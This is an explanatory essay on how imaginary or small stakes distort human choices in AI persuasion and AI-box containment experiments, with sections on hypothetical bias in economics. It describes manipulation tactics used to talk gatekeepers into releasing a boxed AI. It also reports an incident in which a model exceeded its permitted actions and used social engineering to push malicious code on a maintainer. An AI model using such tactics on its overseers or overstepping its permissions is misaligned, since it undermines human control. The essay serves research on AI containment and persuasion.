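# How role-play stakes distort human behaviour in AI persuasion and containment experiments

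## What role-play stakes are and why AI experiments use them

Researchers often ask participants to play a role in persuasion evaluations, which test how far an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions, and in containment experiments, which test whether people would keep a dangerous system confined. A participant may play someone who guards a dangerous AI, receives a fraudster's messages, or runs the company that built the system. The participant usually has far less to gain or lose than someone really in that situation, and that may change what the participant does.

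In a containment experiment, a volunteer might play a guard who is alone at a terminal with an AI that could destroy humanity, and who is the only person able to let it out. If the volunteer lets it out, the session simply ends, whereas a real guard could lose everything and would know this throughout the conversation. The volunteer might therefore give way more easily, out of boredom, curiosity or a wish to see what happens next. But the missing stakes can also make the volunteer harder to persuade. A real AI might offer to cure the illness that is killing the guard's child, but a volunteer loses nothing by refusing an imaginary cure. A volunteer who treats the exercise as a game to win also doesn't need to answer any of the AI's arguments.

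Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people choose when nothing depends on the choice and what they choose when something does. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects many definitions, most of which compare what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. The bias is harder to measure in the guard's case, because nobody can reproduce the real stakes for comparison.

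### The kinds of stake

The simplest experimental design has no stakes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. A participant whose rating moved from 40 to 60 gained and lost nothing. Participants also gave their own opinions rather than playing a role.

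Role-play stakes are gains and losses that exist only in the fiction a participant acts out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND, the American research institute behind the exercise, says the participants "role-play" members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Their advice affects the country's safety only within the scenario.

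Making imaginary stakes larger, even as large as the end of humanity, may not make up for their being imaginary. *Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) compared how hard people worked for real and hypothetical payments. The hypothetical payments increased effort slightly, but far less than real money did, even after the researchers had inflated the imaginary sums enormously. The result carries over only loosely to AI persuasion experiments, because working hard at a task is different from resisting an argument.

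Small money is a token payment that depends on what the participant does. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first ran the AI-box experiment in 2002, playing the AI himself. The guard would receive $10 in one test and $20 in the other for not releasing the AI. These small sums of real money stood in for the far greater loss that releasing a dangerous AI could cause.

Believed stakes are consequences that researchers have invented but participants think are real. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. In the public policy studies, participants could give up some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to support a civic non-profit. The non-profit did not exist, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look it up. A stake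 like this should work as well as a real one, but only on participants who believe in it.

Real stakes are consequences that the participant or someone else will actually bear because of the participant's choice. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions. To count as a signer, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a first name, last name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Real stakes can still be small. The researchers describe these acts as relatively low-cost, and signing a petition is much less consequential than the decisions that worry people about persuasive AI.

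### Guards, victims and creators

Most of the experiments give participants one of three roles. Guards decide whether to let an AI out of its confinement or give it something such as a password or an internet connection. In a containment experiment, the gatekeeper is the only person who can decide to release the AI.

Participants cast as victims, the targets of fraud or manipulation, often do not know they have a role. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested 101 people with emails designed to get them to click a link. Of those who received emails written entirely by AI, 54% clicked, against 12% in a control group. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build emotional intimacy over weeks of messages and then steer the victim towards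 fake investments. Its 22 participants spent a week talking to two partners. They were told that both were people, but one was an AI. They went along with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. The participants' trust was real, but it did not expose them to the harm a real victim could suffer.

The creator role covers people who build an AI system, release it or shut it down, as well as officials who have to respond to such systems. The stakes here can be confusing because the system may be real when the consequences are not. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, gave 85 people the choice of switching off a robot they had just interacted with. People were more inclined to leave the robot on when it objected. The robot was real and the switch worked, but neither choice left anyone worse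 off.

In red-team exercises, people act as attackers to find out what harm is possible. Unlike real attackers, they have no prospect of a reward and no fear of arrest.

### Why researchers use fiction

Some experiments use role-play because the event they study has not happened yet. No government has had to respond to a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents, for example, so nobody can study how governments behave in one. Researchers who study war have long had the same problem. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend games for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) makes a bolder case for a game about AI strategy. It defines a role-play game as one in which people take on roles and enact a situation realistically, to predict what might follow from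 certain strategies. That definition depends on the assumption at issue, that people who enact a situation will behave roughly as people in it would.

In other cases, the event is common but researchers may not cause it. Victims of romance-baiting frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues, and no ethics board would let a scientist take that much from a volunteer. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, so they settled for small, ostensible losses as a proxy for larger ones.

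Larger stakes are also expensive. With 10,000 participants, a $3 stake for each costs $30,000. A $300 stake costs $3 million and is still trivial compared with what a fraud victim loses.

Research outside AI uses hypothetical stakes too. In *Prospect Theory*, their 1979 paper on how people choose between risky options, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky relied on hypothetical choices and admitted that this raised obvious questions about validity. They argued that the other methods also had severe drawbacks, and that field studies of real economic behaviour allowed only crude tests. Researchers who use role-play to study AI could make much the same argument, which is a fair defence of using the method but does not establish how far the answers can be trusted.

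### Treatment effects, external validity and incentives

A treatment effect is how much the thing being tested changes an outcome. Some people would sign a petition anyway, so counting how many sign after talking to an AI isn't enough to measure the AI's effect. In their second study, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that people whom an AI had urged to sign were 19.7 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic, and that difference is the treatment effect.

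External validity is the extent to which an experiment's result holds outside the experiment. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter. The researchers tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals. The first target was a simple program that changed its choice only when new facts suited the preferences the researchers had given it. When o3 had to discover those preferences, it did no better than chance. The researchers then replaced the program with people who acted out assigned preferences, and later with people who followed their own. Against human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see what the target knew and wanted. Judging o3 by the first experiment alone would have badly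 underrated its ability to persuade people.

A task is incentive-compatible if participants do best by acting on their true preferences or beliefs. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) mentions a standard procedure for measuring what a product is worth to someone. For example, a shopper names the most she would pay for a jar of honey, and the experimenter draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure, and otherwise she buys nothing. Suppose the honey is worth £5 to her. If she says £8, she may have to pay £7, and if she says £3, she may miss the chance to buy at £4. She therefore does best by saying £5, which is what the honey is worth to her.

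A task can pay participants without being incentive-compatible. In the AI-box experiment, the guard earned $10 for refusing to release the AI, whatever the guard had come to believe about it. A guard who was genuinely convinced by the AI would have had to give up $10 to act on that belief. Akbulut and colleagues call their experiment incentive-compatible, and it was for participants who believed the non-profit was real, since giving made sense only if they wanted the cause to have the money.

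### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether role-play "works" are often asking different questions, one of which is whether it changes the average choice. If a researcher wants to know what share of guards would release an AI, or how often officials would order a shutdown, the main concern is ordinary hypothetical bias. Fitzgerald calls such studies, which measure what people choose without comparing treatments, "elicitation experiments".

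Role-play may also change the measured effect of the AI. Most persuasion evaluations are what Fitzgerald calls intervention experiments, which compare people who met the AI with people who did not. The relevant bias in these experiments is interactive hypothetical bias, the difference between a treatment effect measured without real stakes and the same effect measured with them. Either bias can occur without the other, as two invented cases show. The figures are percentages of guards who release the AI after reading a leaflet or after talking to the AI, with equal numbers of guards in every group.

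| | Leaflet, no stakes | AI, no stakes | Leaflet, real stakes | AI, real stakes | Hypothetical bias (average choice) | Interactive hypothetical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 points | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Case B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 − 30 = 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 points |

In case A, the role-playing guards release the AI far too readily, but the experiment still measures the AI's influence exactly. In case B, the guards' behaviour looks right on average, but the AI's apparent influence comes entirely from the missing stakes. Fitzgerald proves that, in general, the bias in the average does not reveal the bias in the effect, and that the two can even have opposite signs.

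*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) took five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, and imitated each with four styles of hypothetical scenario. Across the 20 experiments, with 16,114 participants, the scenarios nearly always predicted the direction of the real effect correctly, but they did not reliably predict its size. No one knows whether hypothetical scenarios would predict the effects of an AI that argues back for an hour equally well.

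A single success under role-play can prove that something is possible, but not necessarily that it would happen with real stakes. Yudkowsky aimed the AI-box experiment at people who said they could not imagine any AI talking them into releasing it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a flat "never", whatever the average result. A person who clicks a link in a phishing email has done what a criminal needs, so one click proves that such clicks happen. A volunteer who releases an imaginary AI has shown only that someone with at most $20 to lose can give way. What this implies about a guard responsible for the whole world depends on how the lack of real stakes changes people's behaviour. If it makes them give way more easily, a release under role-play is weak evidence that a real guard would give way, and a refusal is strong evidence that the guard would hold out. If it makes them more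 stubborn, a release is strong evidence and a refusal is weak evidence.

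## The AI-box experiment and its gatekeepers

The AI-box experiment began with an argument about how to control an AI far cleverer than its makers. Some people proposed "boxing" it by keeping it in sealed hardware whose only link to the outside was a text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would talk the programmers into letting it out. His opponents replied that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI over a private chat channel. If a human player could talk his way out, a superhuman AI presumably could too.

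Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both released the AI. The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game. He says he followed the AI player's rules voluntarily in both games, but wished he had specified the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The protocol is therefore a better guide to later games than to these two, which made the experiment famous.

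### How the rules change the stakes

The AI player may promise or threaten anything inside the story but nothing outside it. For example, he can't offer the gatekeeper $100 after the game or hire thugs to frighten them. A real AI would face no such restriction. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists deception, friendship, blackmail and bribery among the ways an AI might manipulate its guards. Deception and friendship keep their full strength in the game, because a human player can lie to a gatekeeper or win their sympathy through a chat window. Blackmail and bribery are possible only within the story, so they influence the gatekeeper only to the extent that the gatekeeper takes the story seriously.

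A gatekeeper who keeps the AI in the box receives $10 or $20, which is the only material inducement in the experiment. Yudkowsky calls this the AI's handicap. It gives the gatekeeper a reason not to release the AI, as the danger would for a real guard. Yudkowsky also suggests a harsher variant, an even bet in which a gatekeeper who released the AI would have to pay.

The AI player also decides the results of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't respond that the cure killed the patients. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the inspection finds. A real guard could check the AI's claims and become alarmed if one proved false. The gatekeeper in the game has no such protection, but remains free to ignore the evidence.

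Gatekeepers also lose the usual defences against a hard sell. If one asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. They can't consult friends, and they can't walk away or destroy the AI before the agreed time is up. But they only have to resist for a couple of hours, whereas a real guard might have to resist for years.

The protocol gives the gatekeeper both the right and the power to release the AI. This removes the fear of punishment for disobeying orders, which would weigh heavily on most real guards. The release must also be deliberate, which makes the game harder for the AI than real confinement would be. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does persuading them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

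Gatekeepers may resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal. Unlike real guards, they can also step out of character. If the AI threatens to torture a million simulated people, a gatekeeper can remember that those people do not exist. But stepping out of character can also help the AI, because a gatekeeper who remembers that the story is false also knows that releasing the AI will hurt nobody.

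Finally, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop critics from reading about a release and deciding that they would never have fallen for it, and to free both players from worry about embarrassment. A gatekeeper therefore only has to admit to releasing the AI, whereas a real guard would have to defend that decision to everyone it affected. Gatekeepers still have some reputation at stake, because Yudkowsky recommends announcing each game in public beforehand. Hal Finney, one of his readers, suggested that outsiders should also question the gatekeeper in public before the game. This would have made a change of mind more impressive, and probably more embarrassing for the gatekeeper.

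Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His policy was to play only against confident advocates of AI boxing, and he did not try to recruit typical gatekeepers.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a blog post from 2008. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI, and the only figure he quotes is $5,000. In 2002 he would have paid a gatekeeper who refused, but in these games a gatekeeper who released the AI paid him. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes him as "often able" to persuade gatekeepers, which is generous for three wins in five games.

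Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large ones. Five games are too few to establish that the larger stakes made the gatekeepers more stubborn. If the money made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were always going to give way, three of the ten possible pairs of gatekeepers for the small games would consist of two who give way. A result this lopsided would therefore occur by chance 30% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.3). Even if Yudkowsky had lost all three larger games, p would have been 0.1, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

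The games differed in more than money. The 2002 gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine losing, whereas Yudkowsky thought the people offering thousands were "just curious". He checked that they could afford to lose, which made the stakes matter less. His own incentives as their opponent had also changed, because he now stood to win a large sum. All the gatekeepers had chosen to play, so they may not resemble people who would guard a real AI.

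The gatekeeper who released the AI in the first of these larger games later said that they had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because they wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. They doubted that he could beat anyone with a meaningful outside motive to win. If so, the stakes gave this gatekeeper no real motive to win.

### A worked illustration of the gatekeeper's choice

A simple model shows why a bet might decide one gatekeeper's choice and leave another's unchanged. Suppose a gatekeeper releases the AI when

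E + w × R > P + w × L

E is the value of playing along, which might include satisfying curiosity or pleasing the other player. R is the value of the in-story reasons for release, such as cures for diseases, and L is the in-story loss that release might bring, such as the end of humanity. P is the real money that release costs the gatekeeper, either a payment they don't receive or a bet they lose. The weight w measures how far the gatekeeper treats the story as real, from 0 for someone who sees only words on a screen to 1 for someone who acts as if everything in the story were true.

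The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose E is $50 and L is worth $1,000,000 to the gatekeeper. If the AI has argued badly, the gatekeeper values R at $900,000, so refusal is worth $100,000 more than release within the story. If the AI has argued well, the gatekeeper values R at $1,100,000, so release is worth $100,000 more than refusal. The gatekeeper releases the AI when $50 + w × (R − L) exceeds P.

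| Weight on the story (w) | AI's argument | $50 + w × (R − L) | Choice when P = $10 | Choice when P = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Bad | $40 | Release | Refuse |
| 0.0001 | Good | $60 | Release | Refuse |
| 0.01 | Bad | −$950 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.01 | Good | $1,050 | Release | Refuse |
| 0.99 | Bad | −$98,950 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.99 | Good | $99,050 | Release | Release |

When w is near 0, the AI's argument makes no difference. The gatekeeper compares the value of satisfying their curiosity with the money at stake, so they release the AI in the $10 game and refuse in the $5,000 game. When w is near 1, the money makes no difference and only the argument matters. A gatekeeper with a weight of 0.01 behaves in the $10 game exactly like someone who believes the story, but $5,000 is enough to make them reject a good argument. With these numbers, a good argument outweighs the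 $5,000 bet only if w is above about 0.05.

Large bets can therefore stop people from releasing the AI out of curiosity, but they can also stop people from acting on arguments that would have convinced them in the real situation. Pride can also lead a gatekeeper to refuse. If losing would embarrass a gatekeeper as much as losing $100, E is −$100, and someone with a weight of 0.0001 refuses even in the $10 game. The players normally publish only the outcome, so outsiders can't tell which of these kinds of gatekeeper took part.

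### Later games and the fight for attention

The illustration treats w as fixed, but a skilled AI player will try to raise it. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two games that Tuxedage played in 2013 with other members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He won one as the gatekeeper by persuading the AI player to concede. In the other he played the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, who paid $20 to play and another $40 after letting him out.

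Tuxedage had changed the rules for the second game. He complained that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse other websites during the conversation. Under his rules, gatekeepers had to engage with what the AI player wrote and do nothing else during the game. This arguably makes the game more realistic, since a real guard might well pay close attention with the world at risk. It also stops gatekeepers from ignoring the messages, which was the easiest way to avoid getting absorbed in the story.

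His preparation had the same aim. He researched SoundLogic's moral views and wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, though he expected to have time for only seven or eight. He made his arguments quickly to keep SoundLogic from thinking carefully, and saved his most extreme method for last because it depended on making the gatekeeper "lose sense of reality". He never used it, because SoundLogic gave in first.

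SoundLogic had won every previous game as a gatekeeper, and said he was playing because he couldn't imagine what arguments might persuade him. Afterwards he said the level of manipulation had been well worth $40, so the prospect of losing the money was a weak deterrent. When readers later asked whether he still stood by the release, he thought about it and said he didn't. The release is still just as worrying as a model of a real one, because a guard who changes his mind after releasing an AI can't put it back.

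Tuxedage then sought higher stakes by accepting the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 for releasing the AI, but neither released it. One of them, Alexei, told Tuxedage that betting money had made him think much more seriously about how the AI might win and how to defend himself. This is direct testimony that stakes changed a gatekeeper's behaviour. However, Alexei had also negotiated the power to decide the facts of the story. If the AI argued that 150,000 people would die for every day of delay, he could answer that nobody died in this fictional world. He still came close to losing, and thought he would have lost under the original rules. The money would also have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, so a gatekeeper who supported its work had less reason to fear losing.

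The other bidder, who stayed anonymous, planned to win by refusing to take anything seriously. This worked for a long time, until Tuxedage found a way to make the gatekeeper "personally invest in the discussion" without breaking the rules. The gatekeeper recognised the trick just in time and credited this to Tuxedage's earlier write-ups.

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, did what most players had refused to do and published the logs of a win, with the gatekeeper's consent. The two players regularly wrote fiction together by acting out characters online. They used Tuxedage's rules, and no money was at stake. pinkgothic's main argument was that keeping a thinking being in isolation was cruel. The AI then added a fear that its keepers had already restarted it from a backup, wiping out its memory of earlier suffering.

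The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes after the game was due to end. He could have won by mentioning the time, but he was apparently so absorbed in the story that he didn't think to look at the clock. However, the two players had agreed beforehand that the gatekeeper ran a project with competent engineers who trusted his judgement. A colleague who reviewed the session for pinkgothic thought this might have made the AI seem safer, though probably not enough to decide the result.

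More recently, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described releasing an AI played by a housemate called Ra after about four hours. The two players dropped the payment because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra couldn't afford a sum that would matter. Datawitch insisted on having played to win.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Cost of release to the gatekeeper | Outcome |
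|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | Three unnamed people | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Tuxedage | MixedNuts | None reported | Refusal |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | Refusal |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Release |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Refusal |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Refusal |
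| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not reported | Release |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Release |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Release |

Gatekeepers released the AI in five of the seven games played for small sums or nothing, and in one of the five played for larger sums. These counts exclude the game with unreported stakes, which came after Tuxedage had raised his price. The pattern fits the idea that money makes people hold out, but p is about 0.12. It also depends on which games people report. At least two people who commented on Datawitch's account said they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered whether people usually leave such unsurprising results unreported. If those two games also had little or no money at stake, adding them raises p to about 0.24.

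### Language models as the AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model plays the boxed AI against human gatekeepers. The closest recent study is by Moore and colleagues. In one of its experiments, the people being persuaded acted out assigned preferences about AI policy and earned $1 for choosing the proposal that best suited their role. The money therefore rewarded them for listening to good reasons within the story, whereas a box gatekeeper loses money by acting on such reasons. But nobody in the study was guarding anything, and a wrong choice cost participants only the dollar.

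*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 incident in which a model tried to persuade a real gatekeeper. While trying to solve a cyber security challenge, the model went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was guarding software rather than an AI, but wasn't role-playing, and accepting the code would have had real consequences. The incident shows that a model may try to manipulate a gatekeeper without being instructed to, but one attempt isn't enough to show how often that would work.

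### Does outside money spoil the game?

Some players argue that the game is most realistic when no money is at stake. A gatekeeper might be convinced that releasing the AI would save millions of lives, but still refuse because of a $5,000 bet. That refusal would reflect the bet more than the AI's persuasiveness.

This argument is sound if the gatekeeper can imagine the situation vividly enough, as Tarwedge apparently could. It fails for people who can't, because without money at stake they have no reason to refuse once they get bored or curious. Many players are also trying to be helpful, and may sense which ending would please the other person. A real guard could also suffer personally for releasing an AI, by losing a job or going to prison. But the guard would weigh that risk against real lives, while a gatekeeper weighs real money against imaginary lives.

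The opposite view is that the wins reflect the game rather than human weakness. A reader of Datawitch's account argued that prisoners and prison staff play out the core of the AI-box game a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. Another reader replied with examples of escapes, including patients who slipped away from their escorts in hospital. Those examples don't refute the argument, because slipping past a guard is different from persuading one to let you out.

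The prison comparison suggests that ordinary people can resist ordinary persuasion for years when their jobs depend on it. But prison guards have colleagues and supervisors, and they have no authority to let anyone go. The gatekeeper does, which makes the role closer to that of a parole board, and parole boards regularly release people. Prisoners are also no cleverer than their guards on average, whereas the argument about boxing concerns an AI far cleverer than anyone guarding it.

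Several of the same readers offered to bet money on their scepticism. One proposed to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player who considered only the money should accept if the chance of winning is better than one in eleven. A refusal wouldn't prove that the chance is lower, because many people would hate to lose $1,000 and several AI players have found the game distressing. Still, an AI player who expected to win most games would find the offer very attractive.

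Other sceptics suspect that gatekeepers let the AI out to make people take AI safety seriously, or even that the players colluded. A wish to promote AI safety would count towards E in the illustration, and it is plausible among people in a community worried about AI. Yudkowsky's two expensive losses are some evidence against collusion, since a player who relied on it is unlikely to have played those games. Tuxedage and pinkgothic also let other people check their logs, which makes outright fraud less likely, but even a full transcript can't prove why a gatekeeper released the AI.

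Datawitch defended the game differently, conceding that the stakes are much lower than in reality but pointing out that the gatekeeper's task is also much easier. The gatekeeper faces a human for a few hours and loses only by choosing to release the AI. If people still lose, a superintelligent AI with more time should have a better chance of getting out. Datawitch accepted that the two differences might not balance, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

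### Whether it can happen and how often

The games are good evidence for the narrow claim that several people were wrong to feel sure that no human player could talk them into releasing an imaginary AI. Alexei drew this lesson even though he won. He told Tuxedage that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

Estimating how often a guard would give way is much harder. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample of all possible gatekeepers, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. That range accounts for the small sample, but not for the missing stakes or the fact that the gatekeepers chose to play.

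The exact rate of release matters, although some people argue that it hardly does because one escape could be enough for a catastrophe. If a guard has a 1% chance of giving way in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations is about 63%. With a chance of one in a million, it is about 0.01%. Knowing only that a release can happen, we can't tell whether a lone guard would be a hopeless safeguard or quite a good one.

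## How choices change when nothing is paid or lost

Players of the AI-box game could only argue about whether money makes a gatekeeper behave more realistically. Economists have tested a similar question for decades by offering one group a choice with real money and another group the same choice with imaginary money. They have studied things that guards, fraud victims and donors all have to do, such as give something up, take a risk or spot a mistake, although they have not put anyone in charge of a dangerous AI.

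### Why economists pay for choices

The economist Vernon Smith did as much as anyone to make paying participants the rule. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), he argued that a credible experiment needs real people making real decisions about things of real value. By 1982 he had settled on conditions a reward must meet to govern what people do. They must always want more of it (nonsatiation). It must depend on what they choose (saliency), so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. It must also outweigh everything else they care about during the session (dominance), including the effort of thinking and the pleasure of the game.

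The bets in the AI-box games met the first two conditions but often failed the third. SoundLogic, for instance, didn't mind losing his $40.

Smith accepted that role-play, in which people are told to act as if their profits were real, could be useful, but he expected the results to vary more with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task. In 1976 he had been harsher, calling such imaginary values "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", by which he meant the effort of making a decision. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, quote this passage and trace his view to the repetitive experimental markets he had observed, where prices failed to settle sharply unless the traders earned real money. Boredom may explain much of that, and Camerer and Hogarth doubt that the lesson holds for less tiring tasks.

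Their survey also describes what influences people's choices when money doesn't. In some experiments, participants bet hundreds of times on whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes on 60% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on red every time. Participants bet on green surprisingly often, perhaps because always giving the same answer is dull, but they do so less when correct bets pay more. Camerer and Hogarth interpret several other results in the same way. In their view, people want to look generous or daring, or to please the experimenter, and money partly displaces those aims. This effect is different from money making people try harder, and the two differ greatly in size.

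### How often the typical choice changes

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies in their review that compared imaginary stakes with real ones, and in 26 of them (72%) the typical choice changed on at least one measure. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, since a study with several measures has several chances to show a change. The sample was also informal, made up of studies that Camerer and Hogarth already knew about plus every relevant article from four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998.

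The same review is famous for concluding that incentives most often have no effect on average performance. The two findings are compatible, although they appear to conflict. Many of the 74 studies compared a small payment with a larger one, and raising a payment changed behaviour less often than introducing one. "Performance" also covers tasks with a right answer, such as remembering a list, whereas deciding how much to give a stranger has no right answer.

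Fitzgerald also cites a 2008 review by Harrison and Rutström of 35 studies on what people would pay for things. All but two found some difference between imaginary and real choices, but the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

### Purchases

People say they would buy far more than they actually do. In a 1995 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, Cummings, Harrison and Rutström offered people a juicer, chocolates or a calculator. When the offer was hypothetical, 31% said they would buy, but only 9% bought when it was real. Similarly, more people say they intend to vote, or that they have voted, than actually vote.

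Much of the research on this bias comes from environmental economics. A clean river has no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay for one, and then have to judge how accurate the answers are. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both hypothetical and actual payments. In the median comparison, the amount people said they would pay was 1.35 times what they actually paid. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to about 25.

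Fitzgerald reports that estimates of overstatement across meta-analyses range from 35% to 200%, taking the higher figure from 2001 work by the economist John List. A few very large overstatements pull the mean far above the median, which helps explain the gap. The mean ratio in Murphy and colleagues' data was 2.60, an overstatement of 160%. A later and larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

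The exaggeration also seems to grow with the sum. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts that people who say they would pay $7.18 would really pay $3.89, while those who say $26.55 would pay only $10.24. Some of this may be an artefact, since studies whose participants exaggerate more will tend to report higher stated values. The bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they named a sum. It was larger among students, but the student studies all took place in laboratories, so either the students or the setting could be the cause.

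None of these ratios can predict how many gatekeepers would release an AI. Murphy and colleagues measured sums of money and had to exclude 13 studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes. Those yes-or-no studies are closer to a gatekeeper's choice, as is the juicer experiment, in which the overstatement was more than threefold.

### Generosity

Economists usually measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Camerer and Hogarth found that people usually kept substantially more when the money was real. Later evidence is more mixed. *Experimental methods*, Gneezy's 2026 review of the field's customs, lists several studies in which real money made people less generous, but also one with $10 at stake in which it made no clear difference. Overall, he judges that real money makes people slightly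 less generous, at least for the sums that laboratories normally pay.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people in Britain, recruited through the research website Prolific, to divide £1. One group knew that the payments were real, another that one person in ten would receive real money, and the last that the payments were hypothetical. All three groups gave away about 42% on average. The only clear difference was that answers varied less when the money was imaginary, because more people chose an even split and fewer gave everything away. This contradicts the usual expectation that unpaid answers are more scattered.

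The researchers then repeated the experiment with 308 people and £5. Those playing for real money gave away an average of 31.4%, nearly a quarter less than the 41.1% in the hypothetical group. People with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, about the same as the hypothetical group. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that £1, or a small chance of £5, is too little for people to treat as real money.

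The difference between real and imaginary money at £5 is solid, and the larger sum is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't fully establish that it was the cause. The researchers assigned people at random to the three kinds of payment but not to the two sums. The £5 version took place four years later with older participants, and it did not begin with the tasks on risk and patience that came first in the £1 version.

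A further experiment raises doubts about how people interpret "hypothetical". The researchers gave each of 299 new participants one of three sets of instructions for an unpaid £5 game, and asked how likely anyone was to receive real money.

| Instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share who expected no real payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" the situation | 40% | 10% |
| The payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
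| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% |

Nearly everyone passed an attention check, so carelessness doesn't explain this. The question may have made some people suspicious, since it hinted that real payment was possible. But the wording also affected how much people gave, with an average of £2.03 among those who read that the money was not real and £1.64 among those who read that it was hypothetical. If many people in a "hypothetical" group think they might be paid, comparing them with a paid group will understate the effect of having nothing at stake. Some of the studies that found no difference may have this flaw.

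Stakes can also change how much people will sacrifice for a principle. In the ultimatum game, one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and the second person can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers they consider unfair, but Gneezy describes an experiment in northeast India in which they rejected such offers less often as the stakes rose. He compares fairness to other goods, which people buy less of when the price rises.

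### Risk and patience

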